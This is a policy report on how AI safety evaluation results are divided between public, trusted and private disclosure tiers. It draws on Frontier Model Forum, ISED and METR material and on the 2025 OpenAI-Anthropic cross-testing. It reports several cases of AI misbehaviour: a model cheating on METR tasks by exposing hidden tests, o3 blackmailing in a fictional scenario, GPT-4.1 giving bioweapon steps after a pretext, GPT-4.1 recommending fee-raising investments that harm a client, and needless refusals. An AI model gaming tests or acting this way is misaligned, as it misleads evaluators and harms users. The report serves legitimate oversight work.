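# Tiered Sharing of AI Safety Evaluation Results Between Developers, Deployers and Regulators

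## What evaluation results are and who wants them

Tiered sharing of AI safety evaluation results means giving different recipients different amounts of detail about how an AI model performed in safety tests. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what people can make it do despite its safeguards. It might test whether a model can troubleshoot a virology experiment, break into a computer network or finish a long programming task without help. The companies that build models run these tests before release, and governments and independent organisations run them too.

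An evaluation record consists of the headline result, the method, the settings, the test questions, transcripts of what the model wrote and did, and any weaknesses the testers found. Many people outside the company that developed the model have good reasons to want this record, but some parts of it would help a criminal.

### Who uses a result, and for what

A developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains a model. It usually gets the results first, and it uses them to decide whether to release the model and with which safeguards. Rival developers can use them too. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) argue in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that a company that learns of a new danger in another's model can test its own model for the same danger and revise its safeguards.

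Deployers are organisations that use a developer's model in their own products or operations, such as a bank that builds a customer-service assistant on it. The bank needs to know whether the test conditions resemble its own and which failures it must guard against on its own. It can expect a summary of the results. In one safety framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the developer promises deployment guidance that covers the model's limits and prohibited uses, along with a summary of evaluation results.

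A regulator is a public body with legal power over developers or deployers; the European Union's AI Office is the main example. Kolt and colleagues write that a government body that receives a worrying result could consult specialists in biosecurity or national security, ask the developer for more information, request or run further tests, or change the rules, for example by moving the computing-power threshold above which duties apply. A regulator may also have to defend its decision against the company concerned, and a one-page summary is poor evidence for that.

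Government evaluators test models but usually have no power to issue orders. The British government founded the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Its American counterpart is part of the standards institute NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and since autumn 2026 has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Both institutes have tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. A developer's own results help the institutes decide where to probe, and they can share their findings with the developer or the rest of government. The public may see little of this work. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISSI, whose annual budget of $10 million is about one-eighth of UK AISI's, has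 stopped publishing its research.

Third-party evaluators are organisations outside developers and governments that test models themselves or check the developer's tests. They want the developer's results to compare with their own. A prominent example is METR, which measures how far AI models can work without human help. It takes no payment for its evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it access to models and free usage. It has also tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek without company involvement.

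### The layers of an evaluation record

The outermost layer is the headline, which may be a score or a verdict such as "below the danger threshold". The next layer is the statistical information needed to judge how reliable the headline is. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from Canada's innovation ministry, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. If the evaluator repeated the test with different but similar questions, the score would probably fall between 74% and 89%. A competing model that scored 87% may therefore be no better.

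A score also needs an interpretation, preferably one the testers fixed beforehand. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives the example of a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting on which novices score 60%. A model that scores below 60% almost certainly lacks expert skill. A higher score is only weak evidence of expert skill, because the test is easier than laboratory work, so the evaluator has to test further.

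The next level of detail is the method, which includes how many questions were asked, who or what marked the answers, and which humans supplied the comparison. A change in method can alter what a score means even if the test keeps the same name. For its o3 model, OpenAI took ProtocolQA, a published multiple-choice test about laboratory protocols, and made the questions open-ended so that they would be harder and more realistic. The change was sensible, but anyone who did not know about it might compare o3's score with scores from the multiple-choice version as if the tests were the same.

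The settings record which version of the model the evaluator tested, which safeguards were active, what tools the model had and how much elicitation went into the test. Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Without the settings, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model is incapable, that the testers didn't try hard or that a safeguard blocked the answers. McCaslin and colleagues point to reports that give results only for models with safeguards applied, which makes those models look less dangerous than they would be once somebody finds a way around the safeguards (a jailbreak).

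The raw materials of an evaluation give more detail. The test questions and answer keys show whether the test measures what it is supposed to measure. The transcripts show, step by step, whether the model solved a problem, refused it or found a shortcut. There can be a great many transcripts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a model gets six attempts at each task, or about 1,000 runs in all. The most detailed materials are specific vulnerabilities, such as the exact wording that got a forbidden answer past a filter. The developer needs that wording to repair the filter, but an attacker could use it unchanged.

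Public reports mostly give headline results and little of the underlying detail. The STREAM standard's 28 criteria range from the headline result to the test settings and include one sample question, redacted if necessary. They do not include the full question set or the transcripts, and they cover only the quality of the reporting, so a report on a bad test can meet them. Coverage also varies by subject. OpenAI's August 2026 update of its public safety report on GPT-5.6 has about seven pages on biological and chemical capabilities, six on cybersecurity and less than one on AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research.

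### Sharing results is different from giving access

Receiving evaluation results means reading another party's record, whereas access to the model lets recipients produce their own. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) treats the two separately and adds a third variable, the time an evaluator gets. Its scale for access runs from "black-box" (the evaluator can send prompts and read the answers) to "white-box" (the evaluator can also inspect and modify the model's internal workings). Information about the developer's own tests has a separate scale. At the low end, the developer only asserts something about its results, as when OpenAI assured METR in 2025 that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones. In the middle, the developer describes its methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals.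 At the high end, it shares full internal reports and transcripts.

Access to a model and the developer's evaluation results are poor substitutes for each other. The third-party evaluator Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, and Charnock and colleagues think that evaluators with so little time can often find only the obvious problems. The developer's own results would show them where to look. But a recipient who has the results without access to the model cannot rerun even one question to check whether the answer is the same.

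### One model, three time horizons

In June 2026 METR (2026) published an evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for which it had an unusual amount of access and information. OpenAI gave METR the final model, a "railfree" version, the model's raw chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and answers to a questionnaire about risk. METR set out to measure the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task at which the model should succeed half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. To estimate it, METR runs the model on tasks of known length, fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

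GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model METR had tested with the same software setup. Cheating here means exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. On one task, the model put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests for its work. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how evaluators treat these runs.

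| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

On the first row, the model is roughly on a par with Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. On the last, it can do tasks that would take a person nearly seven working weeks. Discarding the cheating runs isn't neutral, because it removes evidence from the long tasks, where the curve has to bend. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the suite take a human eight hours or more, according to METR (2026), and after the discards several of the most informative long tasks had no data left. The upper end of that interval, 11,400 hours, is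 more than five years of full-time work.

A regulator who received only the figure of 11.3 hours would know none of this. The scoring rule is part of the method, and the evidence that a given run was a cheat is in the transcripts. The settings matter too, because METR suspects that the wording of prompts and task instructions also affects how often a model cheats. A fuller account would show the regulator how uncertain the headline figure is, but it would not provide one correct number. METR had the whole record of its own test and regards none of the three figures as robust.

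METR still judged that the model was not far beyond the state of the art and fell short of the "Critical" level for self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared with it. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the published text. METR reports that this review did not change any of its conclusions. It adds that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that the public should not treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

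### Why not publish everything, or nothing

The most serious objection to publishing transcripts is the information hazard, the risk that true information helps someone cause harm. Some tests of weapons knowledge consist of detailed questions about how to make weapons, along with the correct answers, and ISED compares a full public account of jailbreak tests to a step-by-step playbook for attacking the model.

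Commercial objections are weaker morally but strong in practice. Charnock and colleagues note that a developer's records can expose how it selects training data or builds the software around a model, both of which competitors would like to copy. Kolt and colleagues add that disclosure can damage a developer's reputation and expose it to lawsuits. They also worry that a legal duty to disclose test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously, since a company cannot be made to disclose a danger it never looked for.

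Publishing a test's questions and answers can also make the test unreliable, because developers train models on vast amounts of public text and a later model can then score well from memory. ISED therefore proposes that evaluators withhold part of each test set. It argues that this part has to be large, because a developer could use the released questions to generate similar ones for training.

Full secrecy avoids all these problems, but it also prevents outsiders from finding errors. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests for its diesel cars, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while patients took it. Those were deliberate deceptions, and they show what a company can hide when it controls the evidence. Honest mistakes are probably more common in a field where testers work against release dates. METR (2026)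 acknowledged in March that it had made one in the statistical model behind its time horizons, and that correcting it cut the figures for recent models by up to 20%. Outsiders can redo METR's calculation because it publishes its data and analysis code, but they can't do the same for a developer's unpublished tests.

The same openness that helps outsiders check results can also make scores easier to inflate. The blog post *How to game the METR plot* used METR's published task data to count the tasks that fell between one and four hours, the range in which the best models of 2025 were improving. There were 14, far too few to support the sweeping claims people were making from the chart. Nobody could have made this valuable criticism from the headline figures. But the post also warned that the topics of those tasks were public, so a developer could easily inflate its score by training on similar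 material, perhaps without meaning to.

### The middle course

Tiered sharing is meant to preserve scrutiny of evaluation results while limiting the damage that disclosure could do. It divides the record into disclosure tiers, each pairing a level of detail with the recipients allowed to see it. ISED distinguishes three groups of recipients: the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer whose model has the weakness. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of leading developers, has its own tiers. STREAM applies the idea on a small scale by letting a developer leave hazardous details out of its public report if it gives them to an independent body and publishes a statement from that body.

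No such arrangement removes the conflict. Each added recipient could leak the results, and an error can go uncorrected in any layer that only its author sees. How well a scheme works depends on the answers to four questions, and the GPT-5.6 Sol case illustrates each of them.

- **What goes in which tier?** The transcripts that show how the model cheated would let others check METR's scoring, and they would also teach other people how to beat the test.
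- **Who is admitted?** A government evaluator has an obvious claim to see them, a bank that uses the model a weaker one, and a rival developer might learn as much about OpenAI's technology as about its safety.
- **Who may rely on whom?** Reliance means using another body's assessment in one's own decision instead of repeating the work. A regulator might accept METR's judgement and save itself a thousand runs, or it might decide that a review under a non-disclosure agreement is not independent enough.
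- **How does anyone check the claims?** METR's conclusion leaned partly on scores that OpenAI supplied, and a recipient further down the chain needs some way to tell whether those scores were accurate and whether OpenAI left any out.

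## Sorting an evaluation result into public, restricted and private parts

After a biology evaluation, a developer must decide, item by item, how much of the record to publish. The industry's own guide to that decision is *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI Bio Safety Evaluations* (2025), which the Frontier Model Forum wrote after discussions with experts and presents as the preliminary thinking of its member companies. It covers benchmarks (fixed sets of questions), red-teaming (people's attempts to get harmful output from a model) and uplift studies (measurements of how much a model's help improves people's performance on a task).

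The Forum wants to limit both information hazards and what it calls attention hazards, where publicity alone can alert someone to a way of misusing AI that had not occurred to them. Its default is therefore to share information more widely only when there is high confidence that neither hazard will result.

### What belongs in each tier

The public tier contains roughly what a research paper would. The Frontier Model Forum recommends that developers publish the research question, the field of biology, the type of test, the background of any participants, the model's name, the scoring method, the main findings and the study's limitations. They should include an example question with hazardous details, such as the name of a virus, blacked out. The findings should include how well any human participants performed and a general level of risk before and after safeguards. When the test is a public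 benchmark, anyone can already read the questions, so developers should publish the methods and results in full.

A narrower tier is for "trusted networks". These include government agencies, trusted researchers, other AI developers, important suppliers and intermediaries, though the Forum gives no procedure for deciding who qualifies. Developers may give them four kinds of detail:

- the full threat model, which describes who might cause harm, by what route and with what help from AI
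- the in-depth method, including material too sensitive or commercially valuable to publish
- the detailed interpretation, which explains what the scores imply about real-world harm
- the elicitation, which the Forum calls "model enhancements"

The private tier is for people who need the information to make a decision, such as the developer, a deployer, the evaluator or a national security agency. It holds specific vulnerabilities, the training data that made the model better at biology, and non-public test sets. However, a developer may announce that it left virology data out of training, and evaluators may share private test sets through a trusted network. A tester may also tell that network that a weakness exists, without identifying the model or the method.

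The Forum recommends publishing information in the public tier. It mostly limits who may receive restricted and private information, rather than recommending that developers share it. Government agencies can receive private material "when appropriate", and the developer judges when that is.

### What changes when the finding is alarming

Many of these placements are provisional. The Frontier Model Forum lists 18 kinds of information and marks eight as dependent on the results. Four of the eight are public by default: the model's name, the example tasks, the analysis method and the main findings. Three go to trusted networks (the threat model, the detailed interpretation and the elicitation), and one, the specific vulnerability, is private. Under the footnotes, developers may also be vaguer about the participants and the sub-field of biology, neither of which is marked in the main list.

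A main finding would normally be public, but the developer may move it to a stricter tier if it confirms a new biological threat or reveals an exploitable weakness. A capability threshold is the level of ability at which a company's policy calls for stronger safeguards. If the model has crossed one, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little more than the overall level of risk. The Forum refers to a "significant" increase in biological risk but gives no measure of it.

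Developers may later share a vulnerability more widely, either once they have patched it or after a preset period, for which the Forum suggests 12 months. Because either condition is enough, developers could release the details before fixing the vulnerability. Elsewhere in the guide, however, the Forum advises developers not to publish findings that point to an exploitable vulnerability until they have fixed it. The difference matters most for models whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. A patch can't reach copies that people have already downloaded, so only the time limit can apply to them.

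The advice on naming models has a similar gap. The Forum wants developers to name a model that is already publicly available, so that outside security experts can help reduce the danger, but it advises against naming a model if the results show a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A developer that finds such a weakness in a model it has already released gets contradictory advice.

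### One uplift study, sorted twice

In an invented example, a developer wants to know whether its unreleased model helps beginners plan laboratory work with a dangerous virus. It recruits 60 biology undergraduates. Thirty use the model and internet search, and the rest use internet search alone. Experts mark each student's written plan out of 100. To bring out the model's full ability, the developer trains a test version not to refuse, connects it to a database of scientific papers and spends 200 hours improving the prompts. During this work, a tester discovers a wording that gets forbidden answers out of the normal, safeguarded version.

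In the reassuring outcome, students with the model average 44 marks and those without it average 41. The difference is 3 marks, with a 95% confidence interval from -5 to 11, so the model may have given no help. In the worrying outcome, the averages are 68 and 41. The difference is 27 marks, with a 95% confidence interval from 19 to 35.

| Item | Reassuring outcome | Worrying outcome |
|---|---|---|
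| Research question | Public | Public, without hazardous details of the threat |
| Participants | Public: 60 biology undergraduates in two groups | Public but vaguer: "people with some training in biology" |
| Model's name | Public | Trusted networks or private |
| Example task | Public, with the virus's name removed | Trusted networks or private, if even the redacted task is revealing |
| Score | Public: both averages and a level of risk | Public: the level of risk only |
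| Threat model | Trusted networks | Private, if the possible harm is very great |
| Elicitation | Public: 200 hours and the use of a search tool. Trusted networks: the prompts and training method | Public: at most the hours. Trusted networks or private: everything else |
| Vulnerability | Private until the developer patches it or 12 months pass | The same |
| Test questions and marking guide | Private | Private |

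If the outcome is reassuring, the public gets something like the abstract of a journal article, which shows that the study was small and that the interval does not exclude a modest benefit. If the outcome is worrying, the public learns that a company ran a controlled trial in biology and found a high level of risk. A government agency in the trusted network could receive the averages and their interpretation, if the developer chose to send them.

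Some rows are nearly the same in both columns. A marking guide for work with a dangerous virus is hazardous however badly the model performed. How secret the threat model should be depends partly on the scale of the possible harm, so a developer might withhold a detailed account of how someone could start a pandemic even after a reassuring result. The vulnerability stays private in both columns, but it matters much more after a worrying result, because the wording then gives an attacker access to a model that can really help.

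Only the vulnerability has a suggested release date. If the developer patches the filter after three weeks, it can then share the wording more widely. The Forum sets no date for reconsidering the two averages, so they could remain restricted long after better models have made them harmless.

### Objections to the scheme

Nobody outside the company has to check how it sorts the results. If the results are worrying, the developer alone decides whether the averages are too dangerous to publish, and it may have to decide a few weeks before a profitable launch. Outsiders can't tell whether the details it withholds are hazardous or embarrassing. The Forum also accepts commercial secrecy as a reason for keeping training data private, so a company doesn't always need to cite a hazard.

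The best available reply comes from McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, which requires an independent statement when a developer omits hazardous details. The developer must say explicitly that it gave the independent party the specific information it left out. In the example, UK AISI might receive the averages, the threat model and the test questions, and then state that the level of risk follows from them. The standard covers only benchmarks, but a company could apply the same rule to an uplift study. An outside party would then check the developer's judgement, which the Forum's scheme does not require. That party could still vouch only for what it received and might never learn of test runs that the company omitted.

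A gap in a report can also reveal bad news. If the developer has published both averages for each of its last three models but gives only a risk level for the fourth, regular readers will guess that the fourth model scored high on a test where a low score is safer. If the report also omits the model's name, they can probably identify the model, since few companies build models at this level and many people follow their release schedules.

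The Forum does not address this problem in its guide, but the damage is often limited. A company that follows the guide publishes the level of risk anyway, so leaving out the averages reveals little more. The reader learns that the model is dangerous but not how to use it to cause harm. An omission is more harmful when it hints at the dangerous subject, for instance when a developer that used to specify "virology" now writes only "biology". Developers could avoid such signals by choosing the public items before the test and publishing the same ones whatever the result. But they would then have to leave the averages out of reassuring reports too, and the public would lose evidence that was safe to publish.

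The experts the Forum consulted also disagreed about whether developers should publish their elicitation methods. Many favored publication, but not enough to put the methods in the public tier. The objection is that instructions for getting the best biological work out of a model are useful to criminals as well as testers. As a compromise, the Forum allows developers to publish the effort involved, such as hours spent, or general principles, such as the use of tools.

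This compromise gives readers too little information. The figure "200 hours" shows that the developer made an effort, but readers can't tell from it whether the prompting was any good. McCaslin and colleagues ask for a sufficiently detailed public description of the techniques themselves. They also ask developers to publish a description of the threat model that names the type of attacker, the route to harm and the AI ability that would make it possible. Their example describes a small group of novices with about $15,000 who are trying to make a dangerous pathogen, but it does not name the pathogen or describe a method. This shows that a developer can explain what a test is for without publishing the fully specified threat model that the Forum restricts.

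Some experts think the rules for sharing results should be looser when a developer claims that its model lacks an ability. Developers make such claims in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to release. The Frontier Model Forum reports two reasons for this view without endorsing it. If the ability is absent, the test results contain less that could help an attacker. Outsiders also need the evidence to review a claim on which safety depends.

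When the result is reassuring, this argument is strong for publishing the elicitation details. The claim that the model gave beginners little help is only as reliable as the effort to make it helpful, yet the scheme normally keeps the details of that effort from the public. The argument is weaker for the test questions, which are hazardous no matter which model failed them. The argument also depends on the claim being correct. If another team later gets much better results with different prompts, the published method will have shown attackers where to look. A sensible rule would therefore release the elicitation details of a failed attempt and keep the questions private.

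### Canada's guidance starts from openness

ISED, the Canadian ministry whose guide supplied the confidence-interval example above, tells evaluators to be as open as possible and to justify what they withhold. The Forum, by contrast, starts with limited access and widens it when it is confident that doing so is safe. ISED's guide covers all kinds of AI evaluation and is part of a series by members of an international network of government AI institutes.

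Under ISED's minimum standard, every evaluator should state the purpose of the test, the method, the model's version and settings, the limits on interpretation and any conflict of interest. The developer in the example would have to disclose that it was testing its own product. It would also have to identify the model despite the worrying outcome, which the Forum might not require. ISED wants the settings, including prompts, in enough detail for others to repeat the test or relate it to their own use. The Forum's experts could not agree on a similar degree of openness about elicitation.

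ISED would withhold much of the same material as the Forum, but it asks evaluators to publish a substitute. For the virus study, the developer could explain how it wrote and checked the questions and add an invented question of the same kind. ISED also asks evaluators to analyse what a reader could infer from details of attacks on a model before sharing them. This partly addresses the problem of revealing gaps, although ISED does not explain how to do the analysis.

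The two schemes also treat the developer differently. ISED's separate tier for the developer suits an outside evaluator, who has to report the vulnerability to someone. The Forum's private tier mostly covers information the developer already has, so the main question is whether anyone else will get it. ISED has no equivalent of the 12-month provision. Its default of openness favours eventual release, but it sets no date for an evaluator who withholds a jailbreak to reconsider.

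### What the Traffic Light Protocol adds

Neither guide sets general rules for what recipients may do with the information. Cybersecurity teams use a set of labels for this purpose when they warn each other about attacks. The *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*, published by FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, has four labels and a stricter variant of one of them. CISA (2023), the American cybersecurity agency, reports that it moved to the current version, which introduced that variant, on November 1, 2022. The right-hand column below applies the labels to the invented study.

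| Label | Who may see the information | Possible use in the virus study |
|---|---|---|
| RED | Only the individuals who receive it | The wording that defeats the safeguard, told to named engineers |
| AMBER+STRICT | People in the recipient's organisation who need to know | The elicitation method, sent to UK AISI |
| AMBER | The same people, and the organisation's clients if they need to know | A warning to a deployer whose customers must act on it |
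| GREEN | The recipient's wider professional community, but not the public | News that an unnamed model has a certain type of weakness |
| CLEAR | Anyone | The research question and the level of risk |

The sender chooses the label and can add further restrictions. A recipient must get the sender's explicit permission to share the information more widely than the label allows. The Forum's scheme, by contrast, gives a trusted researcher who receives the elicitation method no standard instruction about whether a colleague in the same laboratory may read it. Labelling the document AMBER+STRICT would make this clear.

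The protocol cannot replace the Forum's tiers, because FIRST lets the sender choose the label and does not list which contents belong under each one. The labels do not set rules for encryption or handling, and FIRST does not intend them to affect freedom-of-information laws. The default community for GREEN is cybersecurity and defence, so a biologist would have to define a different community before using that label.

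FIRST also accepts a risk to an organisation's reputation as a reason to restrict information. That makes sense for the victim of a hack, who might otherwise warn nobody, but it would let an AI developer restrict a worrying result just because it was embarrassing. A scheme for AI evaluations could borrow the labels and their restrictions on onward sharing, but it should not accept reputational risk as a reason for using them.

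### Revisions and extensions since 2025

When the Frontier Model Forum published the biology tiers in March 2025, it said it aimed to refine them. As of September 2026, its *Publications* list contained no revised edition and no equivalent for cyber or nuclear risks, although the Forum had published on both subjects that year. The web version of the tiers was still labeled "preliminary".

Two other Forum projects come close to extending this approach beyond biology. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes an agreement that covers cyber, chemical, nuclear and autonomy risks as well as biology. It specifies what member companies may exchange and how they may use it, but it does not divide an evaluation record into public, trusted and private parts.

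The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* announces a way to measure how serious a jailbreak is. The Forum released it because organisations without a common method may rate the same jailbreak differently and patch minor problems first. Anthropic had earlier published a draft severity scale. In the Forum's version, assessors score four things: how much ability the jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. Each score runs from zero to three, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* explains, and the combined rating runs from low to critical.

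The most important factor is how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do. A jailbreak scores zero on this factor if attackers could get the same result from existing tools, such as the black-market services that knock websites offline. As those tools improve, the same jailbreak could score lower in 2028 than in 2026. The Forum has invited comments until December 21, 2026 and still has to test whether different assessors reach similar ratings. Tom's Hardware reports that the Forum advises against relying on the system in the meantime.

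The announcement does not connect these ratings to disclosure tiers, but companies could easily do so. For example, they could agree to keep a jailbreak rated critical private until they have patched it, and to share one rated low with trusted networks immediately. This would give results-dependent disclosure the measure of severity it now lacks, at least for cyber jailbreaks. The ratings would not help with a result like 68 marks against 41, which involves no jailbreak because the developer had trained the model not to refuse.

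## Sharing between developers and with deployers

A developer that finds a new jailbreak or a dangerous ability in its own model has good reason to suspect that rival models have the same problem. Six large American companies have a private arrangement for sharing such findings through the Frontier Model Forum, the association that wrote the biology tiers.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

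Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the agreement in March 2025. It is voluntary and covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks or tampering with training data
- threats, meaning who is trying to break into or manipulate models, and how
- "capabilities of concern", such as help with biological weapons, hacking or the ability to act autonomously

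A worrying evaluation result would usually belong to the last category. Many other results fit none of the categories. For example, sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them, can harm someone with delusions, but it is hard to describe as a large-scale threat to public safety.

The agreement also limits how recipients may use the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses, all tied to safety or security. A member may use a rival's jailbreak to repair its own filters, to design tests or to create training data that closes a known safety gap, but not to build a more capable product. This restriction is probably hard to enforce, because an engineer who learns how a rival got an unexpectedly high biology score out of its model will still know the technique when she returns to ordinary work.

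In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reported that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used its information-sharing agreement to develop evaluation datasets for prompts with both harmless and harmful uses. The report credits the sharing with concrete safety improvements at member companies but gives no figures and names no model that changed as a result. According to an online comment, *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem*, the full agreement is not public, so it is unclear how or whether anyone enforces it.

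Sharing is also limited by membership in the Frontier Model Forum. Amazon may learn through the Forum about a jailbreak that works on many models, while xAI, Mistral and DeepSeek do not. The Forum plans a pilot with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, while OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Both used the public API, through which customers' software sends requests to a model, and each company relaxed some of the filters outside its own models. All six models were already on the market, so the results could not affect the decisions to release them.

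Access was not quite equal. OpenAI could read and quote Claude's chain of thought (OpenAI, 2025), but Anthropic had to leave out tests that rely on a model's private reasoning (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*).

Anthropic's main tool was an automated auditor, a version of Claude that played the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns and another 250 of 80 turns. A second Claude model scored the transcripts. Bowman and colleagues found no model egregiously misaligned, and o3 often matched or outperformed Anthropic's best models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning a terrorist attack, when the system prompt (the standing instructions a customer gives the model) encouraged it, and a simple direct request was often enough to get their help.

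| Test | Tester | Result | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | o3: about 4% of transcripts; Claude Sonnet 4: under 1% | A Claude model did the scoring |
| Blackmail in a fictional scenario | Anthropic | o3: 9% of runs; o4-mini: 1% | Anthropic had to modify the scenario for these two models |
| Difficult factual questions | OpenAI | Claude models refused up to 70% | o3 and o4-mini refused less but gave more false answers |
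| Keeping a password secret | OpenAI | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and o3 all scored 100% | The test was too easy to separate them |

Both companies had good reason to warn against exact comparisons. Anthropic tested GPT-4o and o3 with software it had built for Claude, and they made clear mistakes with tools in about 6% of transcripts, most often by saying they would use a tool and then not using it. After accounting for the automatic grader's errors, OpenAI found that Claude matched o3 in one jailbreak test. An outsider can therefore make a model look worse, or less capable, by not knowing how to run it.

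The companies exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings, and each published its own report on August 27, 2025. Anthropic's report included transcript excerpts with the hazardous parts removed. Readers could see that GPT-4.1 had given five steps for preparing a biological weapon, but not what the steps were. They could also see that the pretext that worked was a claim to be researching countermeasures against bioterrorism. Such a pretext would normally be kept private under the Forum's biology tiers.

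Bowman and colleagues expect such closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of Anthropic's testing. These exercises take a lot of organising and often need expertise in models the testers don't know well, whereas any developer can use test materials that another has published.

### Cooperation since 2025

In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that the two companies had come close to agreeing on a second round of testing. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, the contract would have been legally binding and included API access to commercial models and a promise not to keep the other company's data. Rai described the talks as continuing, but two days later Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, an article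 on an investment site, wrote that the deal had fallen through at the contract stage. Neither reported a signed agreement. The promise not to keep data would have protected trade secrets, but it might have left nobody outside the developer with transcripts to re-examine if the two companies later disagreed about a result.

Both companies have since given more access to evaluators that don't sell competing models. Anthropic granted METR employee-level access in October 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The developers are also still working with one another. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the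 three companies want to launch a safety standards body, without government oversight, by early 2027.

### What reaches deployers

Most deployers start with the system card, the public safety report that a developer issues with a new model. Its quality depends heavily on the developer. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on information sharing in July 2026, from B+ for Anthropic to D- for DeepSeek and Mistral. These grades are a rough guide for deployers because they also reflect matters such as a company's stance on regulation. Developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks, are no more reliable a guide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them against 65 criteria, and the median score was 18%.

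A large customer can ask for more under a confidentiality agreement, as the Forum's private tier allows. But a bank that receives a confidential test report may not be allowed to show it to its own customers or to the software company that maintains its systems. A small hospital may lack the bargaining power to get the report at all.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act sets a minimum by requiring developers of general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build AI systems on them, so that those firms understand what the models can and cannot do. Annex XII lists the contents, which include the model's intended tasks, its acceptable-use policy, the format of its inputs and outputs, the technical requirements for integrating it and some information about its training data. The list does not include safety evaluation results, which appear instead in Annex XI, among the documentation that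 developers of the most powerful models must keep for the AI Office. If a bank buys a finished assistant from the software company that built it, Article 53 entitles the software company, but not the bank, to the Annex XII documentation.

### What a bank or hospital can conclude

A bank that read the two 2025 reports before choosing a model for its financial advisers would have found a relevant case among Anthropic's simulations. The auditor, posing as a partner in a wealth management firm, gave GPT-4.1 a management directive to raise fee income and asked for a portfolio for a cautious 68-year-old widow. The model cut her bonds and similar holdings from 45% of her savings to 15%, added leveraged funds and cryptocurrency, and calculated that annual fees would rise from about 1% to about 3%.

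The bank could conclude that this model may follow a bad instruction from management, and that the bank needs strict control over who writes the system prompt. It could not estimate how often its advisers would get such advice, because the auditor was looking for bad behaviour. Bowman and colleagues also warn that the absolute scores mean little, since they depend on a fairly arbitrary set of starting scenarios.

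A hospital would have similar trouble with the 70% refusal rate. OpenAI ran those tests with browsing and similar tools restricted, but the hospital might connect the model to its own drug database. It might also prefer a refusal to a confident guess about a dose. Its assistant would have its own prompt, filters and users, which would not match the tested setup. The companies had relaxed some external filters for the exercise, and the models they reached through the API lacked some of the instructions and filters in a consumer product such as ChatGPT.

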